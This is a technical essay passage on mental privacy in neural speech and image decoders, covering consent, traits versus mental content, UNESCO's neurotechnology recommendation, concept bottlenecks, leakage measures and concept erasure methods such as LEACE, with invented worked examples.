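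The right rule depends partly on who holds the vectors. If the vectors never leave the device, a patient who wants to hide an illness from a visitor may need only the output rule. In consumer products, they often do leave. *Mental privacy* (Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, 2025) cites a review of thirty companies' user agreements by the Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit. All thirty companies took possession of their users' neural data, and 29 kept unrestricted rights to access it. Users whose data is held by a company need the recoverability rule, since the company can train a new probe on old data at any time. The use rule matters when a concept shouldn't influence the result at all. For example, a decoder that writes simpler sentences for people whose signals suggest dementia breaks the use rule even if it never mentions dementia.

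### What consent has to specify

The switch k depends on purpose and time because a single consent can cover far more than the person meant. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste describe someone who consents in the morning to data collection by a meditation headset. The same consent lets the headset keep logging small changes in anxiety or attention later in the day, and the user often has no practical way to inspect or delete the record.

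*Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading* (Mecacci and Haselager, 2017) offers two criteria that bear on consent. Concealability is the degree to which someone can use a method without the subject's knowledge, and enforceability is the degree to which someone can use it against her will. For a decoder, both need to be assessed for each concept as well as for the device. A person will notice being put in an fMRI scanner, but she won't notice if a laboratory runs a new probe a year later on the vectors saved from her scan.

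Consent is harder still to establish when the person can only give it through the decoder. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature on speech interfaces for people with locked-in syndrome, who have normal cognition but almost no voluntary movement. It questions whether consent given through such an interface is valid, because a language model supplies part of the output. A user may even adopt a sentence that the model largely supplied because it seems close enough to what they meant. If a decoder prompts the user with "May I mention your illness?" and then decodes the answer, it could supply the "yes" itself. A separate signal, such as an eye movement if the patient can still make one, would avoid this problem.

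### Traits, mental content and unintended speech

The label c also needs a definition. Mecacci and Haselager distinguish traits, which are relatively permanent characteristics such as being prone to anxiety, from occurrent mental states, which a person has at a particular moment, such as feeling anxious now. A person's identity, sex and chronic illnesses can be grouped with traits here because they also stay the same from one recording to the next. The topic of a thought is mental content and can change within a second.

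Malaria can be the content of a recording, as when a healthy volunteer listens to a story about it, or a trait of the person recorded, as when a patient with malaria thinks about football. Removing the direction v from the toy space would remove the topic of illness, but signs of the patient's own illness might lie in different directions, such as the speed or strength of her brain responses.

Testing for traits also requires different data from testing for content. All the recordings from one person share her traits, so a dataset with a single volunteer, such as the MEG recordings behind Brain2Semantics2Text, can't be used to test whether the vectors reveal identity. Always guessing that volunteer is already 100% accurate, so no probe can do better. The same vectors might still be easy to distinguish from those of a hundred other people.

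Unintended speech has to be treated separately, because the user may want to express the same concept at another moment. She may think "I have a fever" without meaning to say it, and a minute later try to say it to a nurse. No list of concepts can separate these two cases, so the rule has to refer to her intention. If i is 1 when she means to communicate and 0 otherwise, the decoder should produce nothing whenever i is 0.

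Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, argue that this communicative intent should guide the ethical assessment of speech decoders. They contrast semantic signals, at the start of the path from thought to speech, with articulatory signals, at the end. Articulatory signals in the motor cortex direct the tongue, lips, jaw and larynx, and most studies find them weak unless a person deliberately tries to speak. Semantic signals are spread across much of the cortex and represent meaning more abstractly. For someone who speaks English and Chinese, the semantic pattern for "woman" is much the same in both languages, while the articulatory pattern differs. Semantic signals are also active when a person watches a film, listens to someone or thinks privately, so a decoder trained on them may produce text when the user does not want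 to communicate. By this standard, the open-vocabulary decoders that work from heard stories or viewed pictures carry the greater risk, since they learn from signals with no communicative intent.

Sankaran and Chiong nevertheless reject a ban on semantic decoding. Some strokes, some forms of motor neurone disease and some progressive disorders of language damage the speech-motor cortex, and patients with this damage will probably need a decoder that reads higher-level signals. They also reject blanket approval of articulatory decoding, because researchers in one recent study could decode private inner speech from the motor cortex, though the signals were fainter and differed in format. Developers have begun to build safeguards against decoding inner speech. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues add that hearing speech also engages the area these implants record from, so a device may pick up what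 a visitor says.

Sankaran and Chiong admit that the notion of communicative intent is still vague. In a slip of the tongue, for example, a speaker intends the meaning but not the word. They suggest that journalists ask, among other things, whether a decoder trained on deliberate communication also works on signals without that intent. Researchers could test this in an experiment. If the decoder doesn't work on those signals, it provides some of the protection without any added constraint.

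### Two kinds of mental privacy

*Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (Ienca, 2026), a commentary on that article, argues that Sankaran and Chiong deal with only half of the problem. Mental privacy in the narrow sense concerns decoding what someone is thinking, feeling, intending or perceiving now, and in the broad sense it concerns statistical inferences from brain data about traits, risks and dispositions. A speech implant could track the progress of a neurodegenerative disease without decoding any sentences, because motor cortex signals contain more than the intended words.

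The two senses involve different harms. Ienca considers accessing someone's thoughts objectionable largely regardless of what happens afterwards, while inferring a trait is harmful because others can build a profile from it and use that profile to set a price, refuse a job or exclude someone. He therefore proposes purpose-bound consent for decoding mental states and, for inferring traits, a review of whether the inference is necessary, proportionate and within the purpose for which the data were collected.

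Traits call for the recoverability rule. An output rule can't protect them, because the harm can occur without any decoded text. Content usually calls for the consent rule, since the user wants to express much of it. But if accessing the content is itself wrong, refusing consent should also make the content unrecoverable, not just keep it out of the text.

The argument doesn't establish which target matters more, and Ienca wants safeguards for both. The boundary between them isn't always clear. He counts a person's level of fatigue under the broad sense and her current feelings under the narrow one, yet fatigue is also something she feels now. Content can also reveal traits. Anyone who decodes "I take my insulin at eight" learns about a chronic disease from a passing thought. One vector can also serve both purposes. Ienca notes that the architecture that reconstructs a sentence could infer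 a trait if developers trained it with a different objective. *Promises but Also Perils*, another reply to Sankaran and Chiong, says of research as a whole that a beneficial clinical purpose doesn't determine how others will later use the tools. The vector's possible uses therefore matter as much as its intended use to whoever writes the rule.

False inferences cause harm too. Chandler (2025) points out in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* that mental privacy may also be threatened when people make decisions because they believe an inference is justified. If a generator invents a fever and an employer believes it, the patient suffers even though her brain signal contained nothing about illness. Traits and content therefore need an output rule as well as any limit on the vector.

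### Protection levels and the needs of the task

*Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reviews privacy protection methods, mostly for EEG, and sorts them into four levels of strength.

| Level | Main mechanism | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| PS1 | Basic control of exposure | Access permissions, data minimisation, removal of names |
| PS2 | Isolation within the system | Training on local devices, protected hardware |
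| PS3 | Statistical noise with limited proofs | Differential privacy, cleaning of representations |
| PS4 | Strong cryptography | Computing on encrypted data |

The levels measure how well a method stops others from re-identifying people from data or models, not which concepts the decoder uses. One of the systems that Sun and colleagues place at PS4 recognises depression from encrypted EEG. The encryption hides the recording from the computer that processes it, but the system is designed to infer an illness. Differential privacy, at PS3, limits the influence of any single training example on the model, so the model can still learn a concept that appears in thousands of examples. Cleaning representations, also at PS3, comes closest to constraining which concepts the decoder uses.

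Their principle of task necessity is more useful here. A system should not reveal or retain sensitive information beyond what its task needs. Emotion recognition shouldn't expose identity, a system that checks identity shouldn't expose emotions or diseases, and a rehabilitation device shouldn't build up a psychological profile. Sun and colleagues call on developers to separate such information from the task during training, instead of checking for leaks afterwards. They also acknowledge the field has no shared definitions, metrics or experiments for judging whether a system has learned mental information its task doesn't require.

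Task necessity gives a clear answer when the task is narrow, but an open-vocabulary speech decoder is meant to express anything its user might want to say. Some sentences are about illness, so the principle can't exclude illness as a topic. It can still exclude illness as a trait of the user, unless the developer shows that good decoding depends on knowing the disease.

### What UNESCO asks of designers

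In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UN News (2025) describes as non-binding guidance for national policies. Most of its provisions reach designers indirectly, through governments. According to a brochure that three of UNESCO's national commissions published in January 2026, paragraph 89 says that states should give manufacturers incentives to build in privacy by design, with privacy-preserving technology as a default feature. Paragraphs 49 and 86 support policies that require an explicit opt-in or another legal basis for collecting, processing or sharing neural data, except in life-threatening emergencies. Paragraph 139 calls for simple opt-out features in devices such as smart earbuds with neural sensors.

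The Recommendation also covers data such as eye movements and heart rate when they can be used to infer mental states, so a designer can't avoid it by replacing the brain signal with data from a different sensor. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, a law firm's summary, also describes a principle of proportionality, under which the use of neurotechnology should go no further than its objective requires.

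Opt-in and opt-out fall under the consent rule. Privacy by design and proportionality could support a recoverability rule, but neither specifies which concepts to remove, against which probes, or to what value of ε. A company could satisfy the wording of the opt-out provision with a switch that hides an inference but leaves it in the vector.

### Permitted and prohibited lists

A permitted list limits a decoder to the concepts on it, while a prohibited list excludes only the concepts it names. If researchers later discover that the vectors reveal an early sign of Parkinson's disease, a permitted list already excludes that concept, but a prohibited list allows it until someone adds it. A permitted list is therefore safer for privacy when nobody can foresee every concept. It also fits the precautionary principle that Szoszkiewicz and Yuste recommend to lawmakers, which is to act on credible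 evidence of serious harm before the science is certain.

There are two exceptions. First, permitted concepts can combine into an excluded one: "horse" and "stripes" come close to "zebra" in the earlier toy space, and "hot", "forehead" and "bed" suggest a fever. The list therefore needs checking for combinations as well as single entries. Second, a failure that protects privacy may endanger the user. If nobody thought to permit "chest pain", a patient who can't speak can't report it through the decoder.

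Permitted lists also limit a decoder's usefulness more than prohibited lists do, because they rule out everything that nobody thought to include. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues cite two speech implants. One used a vocabulary of 1,024 words and produced 78 words per minute with a word error rate of 25%. The other used 125,000 words and produced 62 per minute with an error rate of 23.8%. The comparison is rough because the implants and patients differed, but the smaller vocabulary brought no obvious gain in accuracy. A prohibited list removes the named concepts and whatever is closely related to them. Prohibiting only "malaria" removes little, but prohibiting "illness" may also impair ordinary talk about work, family and sleep.

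The person who uses the decoder has the best claim to decide which content it must not use. Sankaran and Chiong want future users to take part in decisions about fluency, accuracy and checks on intent, and other people can hardly know what she wants to keep private. Her judgement isn't enough for traits, because she can't list those she is unaware of. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste note that neural signals can expose information that people don't consciously recognise in themselves. An independent body with access to the vectors and a range of probes would be better placed to list these traits. In the workplace, the UNESCO Recommendation calls for workers and their representatives to share in decisions about deployment. Whoever keeps a prohibited list should also protect it, because an entry such as "pregnancy" on a personal list reveals roughly what the person wanted to keep private.

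A decoder can combine a permitted list with a prohibited list. For traits, the better default seems to be a permitted list that starts empty and gains an entry only where the task demonstrably needs it. For content, a prohibited list with a consent switch leaves most of the user's language available. Neither list checks whether the user intends to speak, so preventing unintended speech requires a separate check.

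### Concepts that overlap

Both types of list assume that concepts have clear boundaries, which fails for related concepts such as "illness" and "hospital". In an invented set of 200 sentences, 100 are about illness, and 60 of those mention a hospital. Of the other 100, 10 mention one, perhaps because the speaker works there. If a constraint removes illness perfectly but leaves "hospital" in the vector, a probe that predicts "illness" whenever it finds a hospital is right for 60 sentences in the first group and 90 in the second. That is 75% overall, compared with 50% for guessing, so the decoder breaks the recoverability rule through a concept that nobody prohibited.

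Removing "hospital" as well would block this route, but then a nurse couldn't say where she works. "Doctor", "ward" and "bed" would raise the same difficulty, and each further deletion would rule out more harmless sentences. If "hospital" stays, anyone who reads the vector can infer that a sentence has an 86% chance of being about illness if it mentions a hospital (60 of 70) and a 31% chance if it doesn't (40 of 130).

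A compromise is to accept what the permitted concept reveals and forbid anything beyond it. If a is 1 when the sentence mentions a hospital and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes

P( c = 1 | T(f(x)), a ) = P( c = 1 | a )

This rule then allows the vector to support the 86% and the 31%, but not to reveal whether the speaker is a patient or a nurse. She may want to express that distinction, so even this rule removes harmless meaning. The rule also works only after someone has decided that "hospital" is permitted, which no calculation can decide.

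People will also disagree about whether pregnancy, exhaustion or "I can't come tomorrow" counts as illness, and the judge J and every probe depend on their answers. Two or more people can label borderline sentences independently before training starts and publish how often they disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the sentences, a claim that the decoder mentions illness in fewer than 1% of its outputs has little meaning unless readers know how the disputed sentences were counted.

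## Restricting the decoder to a permitted list

Engineers can enforce a permitted list with a concept bottleneck, a layer made only of named concepts, through which everything the decoder takes from the brain must pass. Each concept usually gets one numerical score. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, credit the idea to a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues, who wanted people to be able to inspect and correct the concepts behind a classification. Their aim was not privacy, which matters because a layer that people can read may still carry information they can't see.

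### A layer of 214 questions

Cammarota and colleagues built a bottleneck of this kind into the fMRI image decoder BrainDiffuser, one of the two decoders that failed the hold-out tests described earlier. The bottleneck is a set of 214 questions, such as "Is it outdoors?", each answered 1 for yes or 0 for no. A ridge regression predicts the answers from a person's fMRI, and a second regression turns them into the CLIP embeddings that guide the image generator.

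Suppose that the second regression is linear too, like the rest of BrainDiffuser's pipeline, and leave out constant terms. If x is the recording and s the list of scores, then

s = Ax and e = Bs = s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + … + s₂₁₄b₂₁₄

Here b₁ is the direction in CLIP's space for the first question, and so on. The predicted embedding e is always a weighted sum of these 214 directions, whatever the person looks at. The set of possible predictions resembles the span of the training targets, except that the engineers choose the questions, so they can read which concepts the decoder can use.

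The directions still come from photographs, so if most of the outdoor pictures in the training set show grass, the direction for "outdoors" will partly represent grass, even though no question mentions it.

One advantage of the design is that researchers can check whether the scores reflect the concepts they are named after. Cammarota and colleagues mapped the weights assigned to each part of the brain for each question. The maps for faces, bodies, places and words agreed well with the regions of visual cortex known to respond to them. This is good evidence that the scores reflect the named concepts, but it can't rule out that they also contain other information.

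The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly, with CLIP similarity falling by at most 4% in each of the four people tested. However, *BrainBits* (2024) passed brain recordings through bottlenecks with unlabeled dimensions and found that 30 to 50 dimensions were enough to guide generators such as BrainDiffuser. A decoder that needs so little information from the brain may lose little accuracy when 214 questions replace the full signal, even if the questions miss much of what the person saw.

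The loss of meaning could also be larger than the 4% suggests if that figure comes from a two-way comparison, which has the same weakness as the pairwise identification discussed earlier. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) describes the standard CLIP score in this field as a comparison of this type.

A list of yes-or-no answers also leaves out how things relate. "Dog", "man" and "biting" don't show who bit whom. *Neuro-Symbolic Decoding of Neural Activity* (2026) presents an fMRI decoder that models both concepts and the relations between them. A permitted list for such a decoder would have to cover relations too. "Man" and "hospital" may both be harmless, but the relation between them can reveal that the man is being treated there rather than working there, which a patient may want to hide.

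### Sending only keywords

Murhekar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SENSE*, place the list between the user's device and a remote language model to keep raw EEG on the device. They took the nouns, verbs and adjectives from the captions of their training pictures and reduced them to dictionary forms, which gave a vocabulary of 1,210 words. A caption contains about five of these words on average.

The device works in four steps:

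1. An encoder turns the EEG into a vector of 512 numbers.
2. A second, smaller network moves this vector closer to the CLIP embeddings of the words in the caption. Call the result z.
3. The device computes the cosine between z and the embedding of every word in the vocabulary.
4. It selects the 15 words with the highest cosines and sends them to the language model, which writes a caption of 8 to 20 words.

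The two networks together have about six million parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary processor in about half a second per recording. Murhekar and colleagues tested SENSE on EEG from six people looking at pictures. On ROUGE-1, which measures the words shared with a reference caption, the best version of SENSE scored 31.5%. Thought2Text, a decoder that retrains a language model on EEG, scored 30.0%. GPT-5 rated how well the captions conveyed the meaning of the reference on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave SENSE 1.40 and Thought2Text 1.58. SENSE therefore performs about as well with its permitted list as a similar decoder, but neither conveys much of what the person saw.

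The selection rule always returns 15 words, about three times as many as a typical caption contains, so most of them must be wrong or superfluous. It cannot reject every word in the vocabulary. When a concept is outside the vocabulary, the rule returns the nearest permitted words, and the language model uses them to write the caption. In one example, the keywords for a picture of a boy with a guitar included "train" and "track", and the caption described a truck on a platform. Murhekar and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed number with a confidence threshold in future work.

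Murhekar and colleagues analyze leakage assuming that the device is secure but that someone intercepts the keywords or controls the remote server. They consider two attacks. The first is reconstructing the EEG, which can reveal identity or a cognitive condition. They argue that turning the signal into words destroys its physical properties. The second is inferring the user's emotions or cognitive state. They conclude that this is impossible because the vocabulary comes from objective image annotations and has no emotional categories.

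They argued for this claim but didn't measure it. They did not report trying to predict a participant's identity, mood or attention from what the device sends, or counting the emotional words in the vocabulary. Captions are a doubtful guarantee, since people do describe faces as happy or sad. One SENSE caption mentions a pumpkin with "a spooky face", though the language model may have added the adjective.

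Neutral words can also reveal information about the viewer. If a tired viewer's EEG produces different errors from an alert viewer's, the choice of keywords will depend on fatigue even though "tired" isn't one of them. There are about 2¹¹³ ways to choose 15 words out of 1,210, so the selection could carry at most 113 bits, and telling six people apart takes fewer than three. The actual leak may be negligible. A simple test would be to train a classifier to identify which of the six participants produced a set of keywords, using pictures that all six saw, and compare its accuracy with the 17% expected by chance.

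The device also sends information that the analysis doesn't cover. The prompts include each keyword's cosine to about four decimal places, as well as an object label and its probability. The label and probability come straight from the encoder and bypass the list of 1,210 words.

 

### Changing the list without retraining

SENSE and the 214 questions both fix their lists before training. Wen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Neural Decoders with Language*, describe a method in which users can edit the list afterwards. They call it Language as Supervision. Each class has a written description, such as "A neural SSVEP signal at 10.6 Hz." A frozen text model embeds the description, and two learned projections bring the text and the brain signal into a shared space. The decoder then picks the candidate with the highest cosine:

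ŷ = the c in C with the largest cos(z, t_c)

Here z is the projected brain vector, t_c is the projected description of class c, and C is the list of candidates. Changing C requires no training.

Wen and colleagues first tested shorter lists using EEG from 21 people who imagined moving the thumb, index, middle or little finger. With all four candidates, the best network was right 43% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then restricted each four-finger decoder to two or three fingers and compared it with an ordinary classifier trained only on those fingers. Of the three networks tested, one beat the specialised classifiers on all four subsets and another on three. The third showed no significant difference. At least on this task, shortening the list after training did not reduce accuracy compared with training on the short list from the start.

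Lengthening the list is harder. The researchers tried this with steady-state visual evoked potentials (SSVEPs), the rhythms that flickering lights evoke in the brain. They withheld all recordings for five of 40 flicker frequencies, trained the decoder on the other 35, and asked it to choose among descriptions of the five withheld frequencies. They did this for eight different sets of five. The decoders beat a conventional method that doesn't learn from text, most clearly when they had only a short stretch of signal.

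To test what the descriptions contributed, Wen and colleagues swapped those of the trained frequencies, so that each frequency was paired with the wrong text throughout training. After they reversed the swap in the decoder's answers, accuracy on the trained frequencies didn't change significantly, but accuracy on the withheld ones fell to about the 20% expected from guessing. The decoder can therefore treat a trained class's text as an arbitrary label, so good accuracy on trained classes is not evidence that it uses the text's meaning.

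Even the success with new frequencies came under narrow conditions. The same 35 people supplied the training and test recordings, and the decoder had to choose only among the withheld frequencies. Frequencies also lie on a scale, so a new one usually falls between two trained ones. The method didn't decode untrained words in the speech experiments. A clinic could probably remove a word from such a decoder's list immediately, but adding one may require new recordings.

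### The vector behind a shorter list

Removing a candidate changes the decoder's answer but not z. Suppose a patient's recording gives z = (0.6, 0.8), and the decoder has three candidates, with embeddings invented for this example.

| Candidate | Embedding | Cosine with z |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| Water | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Music | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 |

With the full list, the decoder outputs "pain". If the clinic deletes "pain", the decoder outputs "water", which is false. The vector is still (0.6, 0.8), so anyone who has it can put "pain" back on the list and get a score of 0.80 again. The shorter list therefore satisfies the output rule but breaks the recoverability rule. With a threshold of 0.7, the decoder would output nothing instead of "water", but the lack of output would reveal that the patient wanted something not on the list.

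Deleting the vector and keeping only the scores of the permitted candidates doesn't solve the problem. The score for "water" gives the first coordinate, z₁ = 0.6. The score for "music" gives −0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ = 0.28, so z₂ = 0.8. The two permitted scores therefore determine the whole vector, and so its similarity to "pain". In general, d scores determine a d-dimensional vector if their candidates' embeddings are linearly independent.

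In SENSE, z has 512 dimensions and the vocabulary has 1,210 words, so a full list of cosines would probably be enough to recover the direction of z. The device sends only 15 cosines, which leaves most of the vector undetermined. Sending the words without their cosines would reveal even less.

### How a score carries more than its name

In research on concept bottlenecks, leakage means that a concept's score carries information beyond the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". The score can still be accurate about age.

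An invented example uses four equally frequent pictures and two permitted questions, "Is there a person?" and "Is there a face?". Illness isn't on the list.

| Picture | Illness | Person score | Face score | 25 × (person − face) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient in bed | Yes | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1 |
| A man reading | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pills on a table | Yes | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Books on a table | No | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

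Rounding the scores gives the right answer to both questions for every picture. Yet the person score is always 0.04 higher when the picture involves illness, and the last column recovers illness perfectly. The next stage can do the same using only the weights 25 and −25. Such an offset could arise by accident, for instance if hospital scenes in the training set usually contained people. Joint training can also create it, because it rewards the first stage for passing on any information that helps the second.

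The usual measure compares the predicted score ĉ with the true answer c:

leakage = I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)

I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Normally y is the label that the model must predict, but for a privacy rule it should be the concept to be kept out. In the example, the true answer to "Is there a person?" gives 0 bits about illness, while the score gives 1 bit, which removes all uncertainty about it.

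Noise weakens the leak but doesn't always hide it. If each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, someone who uses the difference between the two scores will correctly guess whether the viewer is ill only 56% of the time. But if the offset came from a lasting trait of the viewer, they could average the differences over 100 recordings and be right 92% of the time. Tests for leaked traits therefore need to combine many recordings from the same person.

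### Evidence from image models

The measurements of leakage so far come from models of images and simple tables, not from brain decoders. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) finds that two models with similar accuracy on both the concepts and the task can leak different amounts, so accuracy is not a reliable measure of leakage.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two leakage scores for four architectures. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the label. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other.

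| Architecture | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, the standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| CEM, with a vector for each concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM, a probabilistic version | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM, an energy-based version | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

These values come from a single training run, so small differences mean little. ECBM scores near zero, and so looks safest, because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, and neither score measures information that bypasses the bottleneck. Before trusting a low score, an auditor has to check that no other path leads to the output.

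*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* also describes a test that an auditor could adapt. The test ranks the concepts from weakest to strongest correlation between their true values and the label. One classifier then predicts the label from the true values of the first few concepts, and another predicts it from the model's scores for the same concepts. If the second does much better, the scores must contain information about the label that the true values don't. With illness as the label, the test would show whether the scores for supposedly irrelevant questions reveal it.

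### Closing the leaks, and what it costs

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the offset in the example, since 1.04 and 1.00 both become 1. It also discards the difference between a confident yes and a doubtful one, which can be a serious loss when brain signals are weak. If only 5% of the training pictures show a dog, a ridge regression on noisy data may never give "dog" a score above 0.5, and rounding would remove dogs from the output. Engineers could set a separate threshold for each question, but 214 binary answers can still form about 10⁶⁴ patterns, so a forbidden concept may remain encoded in the combination of answers or in the mistakes.

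Asking fewer questions leaves less room for hidden information. Without the face score in the example, no linear rule lets the next stage separate illness from the presence of a person. Shi and colleagues explain that large bottlenecks constrain little because, with enough scores, a linear classifier can reproduce the original model's predictions even if the scores are random mixtures of that model's features, in which case the names on the layer mean nothing. A set of 512 independent mixtures is enough to restore a 512-dimensional vector exactly. The 214 questions are fewer than that, but far more than the 30 to 50 dimensions that were enough to guide BrainDiffuser.

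Shi and colleagues limit how many concepts can influence each decision. Their model converts an image and a written query into concept scores, sets negative scores to zero, multiplies the two scores for each concept, and adds up only the largest products. Users can still write any query. Compared with unrestricted CLIP, accuracy was 3.94% lower on average when they adapted the model to a dataset and 9.84% lower without adaptation. They tested photographs, so the loss may differ for a brain decoder.

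In independent training, the engineers train the first stage to predict the answers and the second on the true answers, so the second stage cannot learn from the offset. In the example, the true answers for "person" and "face" are always the same, so ridge regression gives them equal weights. A patient in bed then produces a sum of 2.04 instead of 2.00, which makes the person signal 2% stronger and adds nothing in the direction of illness. The decoder nearly satisfies the use rule, but it still breaks the recoverability rule because a probe can read illness from the scores. The second stage may also produce poor embeddings when a noisy recording gives it 0.3 and 0.4, because it was trained only on clean zeros and ones.

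None of these remedies helps if information can bypass the bottleneck through a side channel. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that closing such channels can substantially reduce performance on the task, presumably more so when the list omits concepts that the task needs. The object label in SENSE is a side channel, but removing it seems to reduce performance only slightly. When Murhekar and colleagues left it out, the best version's ROUGE-1 score fell from 31.5% to 30.5%, and its rating for meaning fell from 1.40 to 1.30. They kept the cosines in both versions, so the effect of sending only the words is still unknown.

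## Removing prohibited concepts from the representation

Engineers can enforce a prohibited list by removing information about the listed concepts from the decoder's vector while keeping as much of the rest as possible. Researchers call this concept erasure. A concept bottleneck instead rebuilds the vector from permitted parts. Erasure needs only a small transformation between the encoder and the generator, the T in g(T(f(x))), so neither has to be retrained. Training the decoder against an adversary that detects the concept is a separate approach. Most erasure methods come from work on text embeddings, where the usual target is gender.

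### Projecting out a direction

The simplest eraser is a projection. Put the vectors of the prohibited concepts in the columns of a matrix C, and apply

T(e) = (I − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ) e

The term C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀe is the part of e that a weighted sum of the concept vectors can reproduce. T subtracts it, which leaves a vector at right angles to every concept vector on the list. The inverse (CᵀC)⁻¹ accounts for overlap between the concepts. Removing two overlapping concepts one after the other would usually put some of the first concept back during the second step.

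For a single concept vector c of length 1, the formula reduces to T(e) = e − (c · e)c. In this invented example, c = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is the vector for "malaria", and all three vectors start with length 1.

| Word | Status | Vector | After projection | Length left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | Prohibited | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Mosquito | Permitted | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.48, 0.36, 0) | 0.60 |
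| Dengue | Not listed | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (−0.384, 0.288, 0.6) | 0.77 |

The projection removes too much of some concepts and too little of others. "Mosquito" is not prohibited, but it loses 40% of its length because it resembles "malaria". "Dengue", the sort of word the list was presumably meant to cover, keeps 77%. The cosine between each projected vector and its original equals the fraction of the length that remains, so a decoder that outputs the nearest word only when the cosine is at least 0.7 would omit "mosquito" and still output "dengue".

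Adding "dengue" to C closes that gap, but it shortens the "mosquito" vector to a length of 0.47. Adding a third independent concept would reduce every vector to zero, since the toy space has only three dimensions. ADA has 1,536 dimensions, which leaves far more room, but the damage to a harmless word still depends on how closely it resembles the listed ones.

The choice of concept vector also matters. The embedding of "The sailor has a fever" represents the sailor as well as the fever, so projecting it out would also remove some information about the sailor from every other sentence's embedding. Subtracting the embedding of "The sailor has a ticket" before projecting cancels what the two sentences share, as in the toy space at the start.

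### The smallest change that defeats a linear probe

Engineers who have labeled vectors can compute the direction from them. *LEACE* (2023) introduced the standard method, least-squares concept erasure. Let z be 1 if a vector comes from a recording that involves illness and 0 otherwise, let p be the share of such recordings, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average vectors for z = 1 and z = 0.

The derivation starts with the condition that a linear probe, which computes a score w · e + b from a vector e, must fail. Suppose that the group averages μ₁ and μ₀ are equal, and that the loss is convex, like the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. Both groups have the same average score, so the probe can't do better than giving every vector that score. *LEACE* also proves the converse, that if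 no linear probe beats a constant guess, the group averages must be equal.

Equal averages amount to zero covariance between the vector and the label, because

σ = Cov(e, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

For a concept with several categories, σ becomes the cross-covariance matrix, which has one column per category. A linear transformation P turns σ into Pσ, so P prevents every linear probe from detecting the concept if and only if Pσ = 0. Many transformations meet this condition, including the useless one that sets every vector to zero. LEACE uses the one that minimizes the average squared distance between the original and transformed vectors.

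It does so in three steps. Let μ be the average of all vectors and Σ their covariance matrix. Whitening multiplies the centred vectors by W = Σ^(−1/2), after which they vary equally in all directions. An ordinary projection then isolates the part along Wσ. Finally, LEACE reverses the whitening and subtracts the result from the original vector:

r(e) = e − W⁻¹ P_Wσ W (e − μ)

Here P_Wσ is the projection onto Wσ. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse takes its place.) For a yes-or-no concept, the formula simplifies to

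r(e) = e − σ s(e) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ), with s(e) = σᵀΣ⁻¹(e − μ)

The number s(e) is the best linear guess at the label, apart from a constant. LEACE subtracts the part of the vector that can be predicted from that guess.

No linear transformation can remove the covariance with z by making a smaller change than LEACE does. To bring coordinate i's covariance with z to zero, the change in that coordinate must have covariance σᵢ with z. Since the change is a linear function of e, it also has covariance σᵢ with s. Its variance is therefore at least σᵢ² / Var(s), and it reaches this minimum only if it is a multiple of s. LEACE reaches the minimum because it changes every coordinate by a multiple of s.

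### What a linear eraser leaves behind

The invented set of 200 sentences about illness and hospitals shows how little the guarantee may cover. Give each sentence two coordinates, one for illness and one for hospital, each 1 or 0. Then σ = (0.25, 0.125), and LEACE produces these vectors:

| Sentence | Number | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness, hospital | 60 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.75) |
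| Illness, no hospital | 40 | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.25) |
| No illness, hospital | 10 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.25) |
| No illness, no hospital | 90 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) |

The illness coordinate is now constant, and the hospital coordinate averages 0.35 in both groups, so logistic regression trained on these vectors learns nothing about illness. But each of the four hospital values occurs in only one group, so a probe that can learn separate intervals, such as a small neural network, identifies illness every time.

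Even a single threshold beats guessing here. Labeling every value below 0 as illness gets 40 of the 100 illness sentences and all 100 others right, for an accuracy of 70%. The theorem allows this because its proof covers linear probes judged by a convex loss, which is how people normally train them, and accuracy isn't a convex loss. The summary "no linear classifier can detect the concept" is therefore slightly too strong.

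A text generator is a deep network, so it can in principle use information that a linear probe can't detect. *LEACE* acknowledges that probes must be expressive enough relative to a model before their failure shows that the model can't use a concept. For language models, it addresses this with concept scrubbing, which applies the eraser at every layer in turn. Engineers could do the same inside a generator, but the guarantee at each layer would still cover only linear probes.

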